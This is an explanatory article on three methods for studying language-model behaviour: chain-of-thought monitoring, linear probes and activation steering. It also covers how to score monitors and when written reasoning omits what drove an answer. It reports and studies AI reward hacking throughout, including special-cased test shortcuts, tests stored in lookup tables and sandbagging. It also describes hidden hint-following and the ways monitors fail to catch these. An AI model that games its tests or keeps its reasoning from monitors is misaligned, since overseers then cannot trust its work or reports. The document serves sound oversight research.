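# Chain-of-thought monitoring, linear probes and activation steering: what each shows about a language model's behaviour

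## What are the three methods, and what does each one look at?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters until the continuations are good, without anyone writing rules for producing them. Developers can inspect every parameter and still not know why the model gave one answer instead of another.

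Researchers mostly study a language model's behaviour in three ways. In chain-of-thought monitoring, they read the reasoning that many current models write before answering. In linear probing, they train a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes internally. In activation steering, they change those numbers while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Some researchers want to predict what a model will do, some to explain what it did, and some to control it. A good result for one of these aims can be of very little use for the others.

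### Inside a transformer

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, here a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms each token's own vector. The layer adds its output to what was already there:

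$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + f^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, and $f^{(l)}$ is everything layer $l$ computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its value at one layer and token an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

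The same token can have very different activations at different layers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and feels great. The versions differ in one digit, which makes the dose either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. They measured how far the activations at that digit pointed along a direction (a vector in activation space) that they had linked to the concept "terrified". Early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but the difference was large in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the words around it. Anyone who reads activations therefore has to choose a layer, and the best choice varies with the property. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language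 Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer open model from Meta, and chose layer 12 for reading deception and layer 20 for reading whether a situation is high-stakes.

### Where the written reasoning comes in

Under the formula above, layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed for this token and all earlier ones, but nothing from layer 21 or higher. If a useful intermediate result appears only at layer 30, earlier layers can use it only if the model writes it down as a token. That token then enters at the first layer, so every layer can work on it.

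A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer or action. Each answer token depends on the reasoning tokens through attention, so different reasoning can produce a different answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as the transformer's working memory and argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through it. This argument covers only some of the reasoning on hard enough tasks. Other relevant computation can stay in the activations, and an easy task may need no written reasoning.

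Developers use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, rewarding them for good final results. In the simplest version, the reward ignores the wording of the reasoning. The main reason to read the reasoning is that, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it may then contain things that training would penalise in an answer. They give "Let's hack" as an example of what models have written before exploiting a flaw in a task.

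### A coding agent that games its tests

This section uses one example for all three methods. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs programs, and developers usually judge its work by automated tests. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of research by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes a case in which Claude had to write a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. Claude then noted a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and wrote a shortcut that relied on it. The code passed the tests but did not work as a general solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. A common form is special-casing, where the code has branches for the exact inputs that the tests use.

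An auditor can establish that a model has cheated in this way without looking inside it. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, has the auditor slightly change a special-cased input to see whether the code still works. *SpecBench* (2026) compares an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, and records agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup table. The three methods are for questions that can't be answered from the finished code, such as whether a run in progress is likely to end in cheating, what led to the cheating, and what would have prevented it.

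### Reading text, reading activations, changing activations

A **CoT monitor** is a second model, or a person, that reads the chain of thought and scores it for a stated property. For the coding agent, the monitor might receive the task, the reasoning and the code, and estimate how likely it is that the agent fitted its code to the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought works far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs. In the summing task, a monitor could point to the passage where the model notes what the test lists have in common. Other passages are harder to judge. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes, among its cases of reward hacking, an agent that wrote that "the tests explicitly set the DEFAULT factors, and expect calendar math!" An honest programmer who reads the tests to learn what the customer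 wants might write the same thing. *TestJack* treats such transcript evidence as supporting only, which seems right. A reader also can't tell from the text whether the reason it gives was the one that mattered, or whether something it omits mattered more.

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. For example, they could collect runs in which the agent cheated and runs in which it did not, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two sets. Sofroniew and colleagues used a simpler method to find directions, without coding data. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed components that varied in emotionally neutral text. Projecting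 a later activation onto one of the resulting vectors gives a score for that emotion. In the summing task, according to Anthropic, the "desperate" score was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

Such a score is available while the model is still writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal reward hacking even when the visible output looks benign or ambiguous. In the summing task, though, the score could be tracking only failure. The model fails repeatedly before it cheats, so anything that rises with failure will also rise before a cheat, whether or not it contributes to the cheating. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls activation monitoring an "unmaskable diagnostic signal", but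 a classifier fitted to a fixed set of examples can't establish that the signal is unmaskable.

In theory, a monitor with access to activations has an advantage over one that reads only text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this by comparing a CoT monitor, which receives the prompt and the reasoning text, with an activation monitor, which receives both of these and the model's internal state. The gap in their accuracy depends on how much information the internal state adds about the property being monitored. This result assumes that the activation monitor has the full internal state and makes the best possible use of it. A linear probe typically takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, and Korbak and colleagues note that one layer's activations do not contain the whole reasoning process. The formal result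 therefore does not show which method is more accurate in practice.

**Activation steering** means adding a steering vector to the activations while the model runs, then comparing the output with that of unmodified runs. Anthropic's researchers did this on coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. This is evidence that the "desperate" direction can affect cheating, which a rising score alone could not show. In some of the runs with added "desperate" activation, the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a monitor looking for signs of agitation would have found none, though it might still have found the shortcut itself. The experiment does not show how much this direction contributed to any particular unsteered run, or whether other directions would have had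 the same effect.

| Method | What the researcher looks at | Observes or intervenes | Labelled data | Access | Sort of claim, for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT monitor | The reasoning text, usually with the prompt and actions | Observes | None to run it; known cases to measure its accuracy | The raw reasoning text | "The reasoning describes fitting the code to the tests" |
| Linear probe | Activations at a chosen layer | Observes | Examples with and without the property | The model's internal activations | "Runs with activations like these tend to cheat" |
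| Activation steering | The change in output after adding a vector | Intervenes | Contrasting examples to find the vector; a way to score outputs | The ability to alter activations during a run | "Adding this vector makes cheating more frequent on these tasks" |

The access requirements in the table largely determine which methods people outside the company that built the model can use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic has a setting that returns the raw chain of thought to the customer, OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries, and no vendor sells activation monitoring through its API. Outsiders who want to probe or steer therefore mostly work on models whose parameters are public.

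### How to score a detector

CoT monitors and probes are both detectors, so they can be evaluated with the same measures. Suppose a detector scores nine runs from 0 to 1. In four of the runs the model special-cased the tests, and those runs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The other five score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

If the developer flags everything above 0.5, the detector catches three of the four cheating runs. Its *recall*, the share of bad cases it flags, is 75%. It also flags one honest run in five, a *false positive rate* of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. Whether a 20% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare cheating is. If 20 of 10,000 runs involve cheating and the rates at the 0.5 threshold hold, the detector would catch 15 of those 20 and flag 1,996 honest runs.

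*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Four cheating runs and five honest ones make 20 pairs. The four cheating runs score higher than 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the honest runs, which is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still lack a threshold that works in practice.

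All these numbers describe one set of runs. Suppose the developer moves the detector to a different codebase, where four cheating runs score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and five honest ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The cheating run now has the higher score in 10 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Perhaps the detector had learned to recognise long runs, and the cheating runs in the first codebase happened to be long. Test data that differ in kind from the data a method was built on are *out of distribution*, and testing on them is the usual way to expose such accidents. For this reason, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks for comparing ways of analysing chains of thought, each with an out-of-distribution test set. The drop can be large in real systems. Three of the five deception probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples from the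 same source, but their best probe reached only 0.706 on role-playing scenarios of a different design.

### Prediction, explanation and control

Even a detector that works on new data only predicts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about models into three levels, taken from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The lowest is association (A and B occur together), followed by intervention (changing A changes B) and counterfactual (in a particular case, changing A would have changed B). Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, researchers can influence refusal under the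 conditions they tested, but they may not have found the mechanism the model normally uses.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether a model gambles differently after a loss or gain that exists only on paper than after one that is settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed a direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and it also separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples. They then added the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs at every strength they tried, including the one that pushed the opposite way, and the median change was always zero. The direction therefore distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but adding it did not reliably change the wager. The push may have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to show much about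 what the model relies on, because a closely related direction also barely changed the model's answer when they asked it directly whether a situation was settled.

Conversely, activations can affect a model's output even where probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) replaced activations in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing an object's activations could change the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but replacing the same kind of activation no longer affected the prediction, so a researcher using only probes would have picked the wrong layer as the important one.

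Steering a model towards a behaviour does not show how the model normally produces it. A steering vector can mix several concepts or push the model into a state it would not reach by itself, and it may be only one of many vectors that work. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention that produces a behaviour shows one sufficient route to it, but not a necessary one, because the model may ordinarily take another. Papers often blur this distinction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence, though they attributed this largely to loose vocabulary in a young field.

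The steering experiment supports the claim that the coding agent cheats more often across a set of tasks when its "desperate" activation is stronger. To explain why it cheated on the summing task, we need to know whether it would have cheated in that run without the rise in activation. A researcher could replay the run up to the last failed test, suppress the activation and see whether the agent still takes the shortcut. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that the rise mattered in that run, although suppressing the activation might also have disturbed something else the model needed to find the shortcut.

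## How much can a monitor learn from a chain of thought?

A CoT monitor is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. Its developer chooses the evidence and the question to put in the prompt, and which scores trigger an alarm. Each choice affects how much the monitor catches.

### Setting up a monitor

A CoT-only monitor receives the reasoning, an action-only monitor receives the actions and the final answer, and an all-messages monitor receives everything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses all three scopes, as does OpenAI. In the summing task, an action-only monitor would receive the shortcut code but not the passage about what the test lists share, so it would have to infer that the code fails on other lists.

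The monitor normally sees the task as well as the chain of thought, and sometimes the task alone is enough to predict what the model did. For example, if a model cheats on nearly every task that has no honest solution, a monitor can guess "cheated" on those tasks without reading the chain of thought and usually be right. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* therefore uses a prompt-only monitor as the baseline for judging what the chain of thought adds.

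The wording of the question put to the monitor matters too, as Kezendirane found in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026). The monitors in this study read action logs and final reports rather than a chain of thought, but the set-up was otherwise typical. An agent had to reconcile a list of orders with delivery records, and was shown a score, which was the share of orders it had marked complete. It could inflate the score by dropping orders from the list or by marking unfinished ones complete. An honest mistake, such as a wrong quantity, could also make the score too high. The monitor gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, with the threshold at 0.5.

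One prompt listed the two forbidden actions as the only ones the monitor should count. A second defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, and had the monitor judge this separately from whether the agent had finished the task. With the first prompt, a small monitor (Llama 3.1 8B) caught 13 of 14 attempts at cheating but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With the second, it caught 4 attempts and flagged no honest failures, so changing the prompt had roughly the same effect as raising the threshold. With the second prompt and the same evidence, a more capable monitor, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 of the 14 with one false alarm. Fourteen attempts are too few for a precise comparison.

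Kezendirane also tested a trick that neither prompt named, in which the agent padded the list with extra orders and completed those. The small monitor flagged all 25 of these runs and Gemini flagged none, so a count of flags alone would favour the small monitor. But Gemini usually described the padding correctly, while the small monitor's explanations described things the agent had not done.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

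OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. By this definition, monitorability depends on the model, the monitor, the evidence and the property being predicted. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) instead treats it as intrinsic to the model under test, but calculates its score from one monitor's hits and false alarms, so a different monitor could change the score.

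Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reports the factors that produced the answer, and it does not depend on who reads it. A chain of thought can be partly unfaithful and still contain everything a monitor needs. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the working.

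Sometimes a chain of thought leaves out something more serious, such as the cause of the model's behaviour. In some of Anthropic's "desperate" runs, the model's reasoning was calm and gave no sign of what was pushing it towards cheating. A monitor reading such a trace could detect the cheating if the trace described the shortcut, but not what caused it.

Monitoring fails when the text lacks the relevant information or when the monitor can't use the information it has. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a clear example of the second failure in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They had models analyse code for security flaws, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. On analyses from the smallest of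 the three models studied, the jury matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and then overflow it. The jury accepted this, although the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. A human expert given the same material agreed with the original human labels much more often than the jury did, so missing information was not the main obstacle.

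Li and colleagues also describe a monitor that correctly identified, on a small balanced set of cases, when a hint attributed to an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result gives no reason to think that the monitor needed the chain of thought or that the chain of thought was faithful.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a reasoning process and compare the text with it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues make this point in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model grade two properties of the text instead: legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains every step a person would need to reach the same answer). Scores ran from 0 (gibberish, or no useful steps) to 4 and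 were reported as percentages. Five reasoning models, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and just under 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

A model could get full marks by reaching its answer some other way and then writing out a complete derivation. Emmons and colleagues tried to limit this by grading only correct answers to problems they expected the models to be unable to solve without written reasoning. The scores are less informative if that expectation is wrong.

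### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Korbak and colleagues set out the working-memory argument for chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2025. The most severe harms an AI system could cause, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning. A model can't do that much planning in a single pass through its layers, so it has to write some of it out in the chain of thought. People can usually read that text because the model learned to write from human writing and tends to use words as people do.

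Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud from a *propensity* to do so. A model that can write a special-cased function without planning doesn't need to write out its intention first. If it writes "Let's hack" anyway, the monitor is relying on a propensity, which can change. A penalty on long reasoning, or training against a monitor, might be enough to change it.

The paper acknowledges that, even on hard tasks, the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to stay in the activations while the harmless part is written out in the chain of thought. It is also unclear whether all of the worst harms require long reasoning.

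*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts a bound on how much a model can do between two tokens. Its measure, depth, counts the elementary operations that must happen one after another without passing through readable text. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because separate pairs can be added in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations are tiny pieces of arithmetic, so the figures can't be read as a number of thoughts.

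The more useful result is how depth grows. For a transformer with $L$ layers, activations of $D$ numbers and a text of $T$ tokens, it is at most of the order of

$$L(\log T + \log D)$$

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest Gemma 3 model. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the bound is on the order of $(L + T)\log D$ and grows almost in proportion to the text's length. Such a network could carry out a long plan without any of it appearing in the text. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), filler tokens don't give an ordinary transformer the same ability, because they let it do more in parallel but add no depth.

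*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as readable if the model learned what to write there from human-understandable material and its developers have not since added new, abstract symbols to the vocabulary or turned the tokens into a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect the count, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. Developers can therefore calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training it, but a low depth guarantees only that long reasoning passes through tokens, which may be illegible. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in the paper, has put the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's model card nevertheless reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"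 has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Researchers can test the necessity argument by adding hints that point to wrong answers. If the argument is right, a model should be able to follow a hint that states the answer without mentioning it in the chain of thought, but should have to write out its reasoning when decoding the hint takes a calculation too long for a single pass through the layers. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found this pattern in Gemini models in 2025. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on eleven models from six families, using science questions that each model could normally answer.

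All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance, frequently without mentioning them. The rate of this hidden following was 3 to 38 percentage points above chance, and GPT-5.5's was the highest. With complex hints, it fell close to chance for most models. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points above chance, but it received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always acknowledged them. The experiment can't show why hidden following fell. A model may be unable to decode a complex hint without writing out its reasoning, or it may be less likely to follow a hint once it has worked through it in writing.

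Dhoot and colleagues then measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it has to answer immediately. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, the difference was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Because models can differ this much on the same task, a developer has to measure necessity for each model rather than infer it from the task.

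The models mostly wrote out their decoding even when they didn't need to. The rate at which they followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and type of complex hint, including those where the chain of thought made little difference to accuracy. This is encouraging for monitoring current models, but it suggests that a good part of what monitors see comes from propensity, the less dependable of the two sources.

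### Catching reward hacking

In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which tested monitoring on the kind of cheating in the coding agent example. They used a less capable language model to look for reward hacking by a stronger one in coding environments, and compared the monitor's recall with and without the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite the work as evidence that a monitor can catch misbehaviour more effectively with access to the reasoning than with the actions alone, because the reasoning often includes an explicit description of what the model is about to do.

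The weaker model's success matters in practice because a developer who doesn't trust a new model will want to oversee it with an older one. The older model may not be good enough to find a subtle flaw in the new model's code, but recognising a stated plan to fool the tests takes less skill. This advantage lasts only as long as the stronger model keeps stating its plans, and the evidence covers only one behaviour, reward hacking in code, in one kind of environment.

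### OpenAI's evaluation suite

OpenAI's December 2025 study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, aimed for broader coverage, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Each evaluation needs a fact about the model's behaviour that researchers can establish independently, so that they can check whether the monitor is right. The study obtains these facts in three ways.

In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change something in the input, for example by adding a hint, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. The monitor must detect from the reasoning whether the change influenced the result. A *process* evaluation uses problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the valid routes, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In an *outcome-property* evaluation, the monitor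 must predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The coding agent would belong here, since researchers can get the correct label by changing a special-cased input and rerunning the code.

The suite's main score is the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and correctly passes 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but a true negative rate of zero, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0. A monitor that flags each case at random with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$ on average, which reaches a maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half, so a score of 0.3 is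 only slightly better than the best random flagging.

Thresholds can also get the same score while differing in ways that matter to whoever runs the monitor. In the nine runs from the previous section, one threshold gave a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%, while a lower one gave a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 40%. Both score 0.6, although the lower threshold produces twice as many false alarms.

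Intervention evaluations need a correction, because some of the behaviour would have happened without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint then accounts for about 12 of the 18, or two thirds. A perfect monitor would attribute only those 12 to the hint, so it should not be penalised for leaving out the other 6. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* divides the monitor's detection rate by this share and caps the result at 1, and OpenAI's metric uses the same share. A monitor that flags 12 of the 18 therefore scores 1, and one that flags 6 scores 0.5.

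However, nobody knows which 12 runs those were. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the metric uses observed outcomes, while whether the hint caused an answer is a counterfactual question. A monitor could flag six runs that the hint changed and six that it did not, and still get a perfect score. A good score therefore shows that the monitor attributes roughly the right number of answers to the hint, but not that it can explain any particular answer.

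Monitoring chains of thought worked better than monitoring actions and outputs in almost every setting that OpenAI studied, and models became easier to monitor as they reasoned for longer. Instead of running a large model at low reasoning effort, a developer can let a smaller one reason for longer and get similar capability from a system that is easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Scores varied between tests and were very low on Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

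Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. In OpenAI's tests on its model o4-mini, extra reasoning improved the monitor's results faster when the monitor could see the chain of thought. A stronger monitor helps only if the text contains something to find. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models that had learned to exploit badly designed rewards, and replaced a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the much newer gpt-5.6-luna. The paper's two g-mean² scores rose by an average of only 0.09 and 0.12, and the highest score for any model was 0.34. Scores rose on the coding and answer-length tasks, but not on a task in which a language model judged the answers. In coding, the chains of thought that the weak monitor flagged contained a draft of the solution, which a stronger monitor could check for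 errors.

When a chain of thought contains too little information, a follow-up question can provide the monitor with more. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. This generally raised the monitor's scores, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly the first time. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply to the follow-up question, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI tried only a few questions and describes the result as preliminary.

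In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code, leaving out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. The release also corrected a flaw in the intervention scores. With 30 runs in each condition, an intervention that has no effect will seem to have one about half the time by chance. The original method kept every problem with an apparent effect, so it lowered monitors' scores for failing to detect effects that didn't exist. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) has since used six of the suite's evaluations to compare 12 models.

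In the new method, the researchers use 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to decide whether a problem qualifies, and the other 12 to score it. A problem qualifies if the apparent effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error. For example, it would qualify if the behaviour appeared in 9 of 18 runs with the intervention and 3 of 18 without it, but not if it appeared in 7 and 3. Using separate runs matters because a problem that qualifies by luck will look just as strong if the researchers score it on the runs used to select it.

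The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. On a test for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run, as it might if the model were learning to hide its reasoning. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for OpenAI to report a score. Many of the wrong answers late in the run were not the ones the intervention had pointed to, which suggests that the monitor had been looking for sandbagging in ordinary mistakes. The decline was probably an artefact, but the test can no longer measure monitorability in the later part of the run, because the model rarely sandbagged there.

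## When does a chain of thought leave out what drove the answer?

A monitor can't report a cause that the model never wrote down. Some influences take so little computation that a model can act on them without writing about them. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to stop writing certain things. As models improve, they can do more without written reasoning and have more control over the reasoning they do write.

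### The hint test

Researchers can't look up what drove a model's answer, so they add a known influence and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a question, then ask it again with a cue in the prompt, such as a note that a professor prefers option B. If the model switches to B and argues for it without mentioning the professor, the chain of thought has probably left out what changed the answer. Models sometimes give different answers from run to run even when the prompt is the same, so researchers have to repeat the runs or pick questions with stable answers before they can attribute the switch to the cue.

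Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this test in 2023, before reasoning models existed, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their paper showed that the order of the answers and demographic details in a prompt could influence a model without appearing in its explanation, according to Duzan and Cooper Stickland's *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). Chen, Benton and colleagues extended this work to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and also studied models that had learned to exploit faulty rewards during reinforcement learning.

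METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied in August 2025 that such traces stay informative when the reasoning is hard. Later experiments by Dhoot and colleagues support this: when decoding a hint took a long calculation, most models rarely followed it without mentioning it. For someone worried about an AI system planning a cyberattack, those harder cases matter more than hints that state the answer outright.

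But a model can also do harm without a plan. If it rates job applicants, an irrelevant detail in an application can shift the rating as easily as a planted hint shifts an answer. The chain of thought can omit that detail even if nobody told the model to hide it, because the detail can affect the rating without any written reasoning about it.

### Influences that nobody asked the model to hide

In many tests of monitoring, the prompt tells the model to do something covertly or gives it a reason to. Duzan and Cooper Stickland call this explicit influence. With implicit influence, some detail of the prompt shifts the answer without any instruction to use or hide that detail. Earlier studies used different tasks for the two, which made their detection rates hard to compare.

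They therefore wrote prompts in matched pairs. Both versions contain the same task and the same irrelevant detail, or nudge. In the implicit version, the user might mention in passing that an airline has been criticised for its labour practices. In the explicit version, the user tells the model to act on that detail and to conceal having done so. (For the multiple-choice questions, the instruction comes from the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.)

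They ran seven reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, on four kinds of task. A monitor based on GPT-5 read each chain of thought and judged whether the nudge had played a part. They told it which nudge to look for, an advantage that a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have. On 120 cases that people had also labelled, its judgements matched theirs 88% of the time. The table gives the share of changed answers for which the monitor detected the nudge's influence. For ratings, the share is of nudges that significantly shifted the score.

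| Task | Example of a nudge | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with a guidance prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | A remark about an airline's labour practices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | The poet is vegan | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Answering hard multiple-choice questions | Solved examples with the correct answer always in one position | 60% | 5% on average for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | Not tested |
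| Writing code with any library | A concern about how a library's contributors are treated | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the everyday choices, the implicit nudge made models switch in 31% to 53% of cases, depending on the model. Yet the monitor usually missed the influence in two of the four tasks, and did much better when the prompt had ordered the model to hide it. The models tended to discuss that order in their reasoning, which revealed the influence. The monitor may therefore have done better partly because the explicit prompts gave the models more to discuss. If so, tests with secret instructions are a poor way to estimate how visible an uninstructed bias will be.

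The last column of the table gives the results after Duzan and Cooper Stickland added instructions that a well-meaning developer might use to reduce bias. For the everyday choices, they told the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The models switched almost as often as before, but the monitor now caught only 5% of the switches. In the rating tasks, part of the drop in detection came from chains of thought that mentioned the detail and then dismissed it. A developer who read them would conclude that the instruction had worked, although the ratings still moved.

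Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found that models write out an influence when acting on it takes several steps of reasoning. To see whether this held for their own tasks, Duzan and Cooper Stickland rewrote some nudges so that the model had to infer them from separate facts. For example, a prompt would scatter three facts instead of stating that an airline's parent company had broken wage laws: the airline flies under another group's licence, that group hires a contractor, and the contractor has paid a fine for withholding overtime. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12% to 51%. It rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5 and hardly changed for Grok 3 Mini. These results partly support the necessity argument, but a monitor that knew what to look for still missed about half the cases.

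The chains also had to be longer for stronger models. Six links were enough to make most of the models reason in writing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. If this continues, an influence that a model has to write out today may affect its successor's answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

The experiment has several limitations. Anthropic's API returned only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so some omissions may come from the summaries. The detection rate treats every changed answer as an effect of the nudge, so an answer that would have changed anyway still counts as a miss, although the researchers screened for stable baselines. A better monitor might also detect more cases. None of these limitations seems likely to explain a drop of more than 40 percentage points between matched prompts, especially since the drop also appeared in models whose full traces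 were available.

OpenAI's evaluation suite had produced more reassuring results, with an overall g-mean² that Duzan and Cooper Stickland put at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Under implicit influence, their own tasks scored 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.18 for multiple choice, 0.49 for ratings and 0.81 for coding. The high coding score shows that implicit influence isn't always hidden. When a model explains why it chose one software library over another, a user's stated concern about the library is an obvious thing to mention.

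### Training a model not to write bad thoughts

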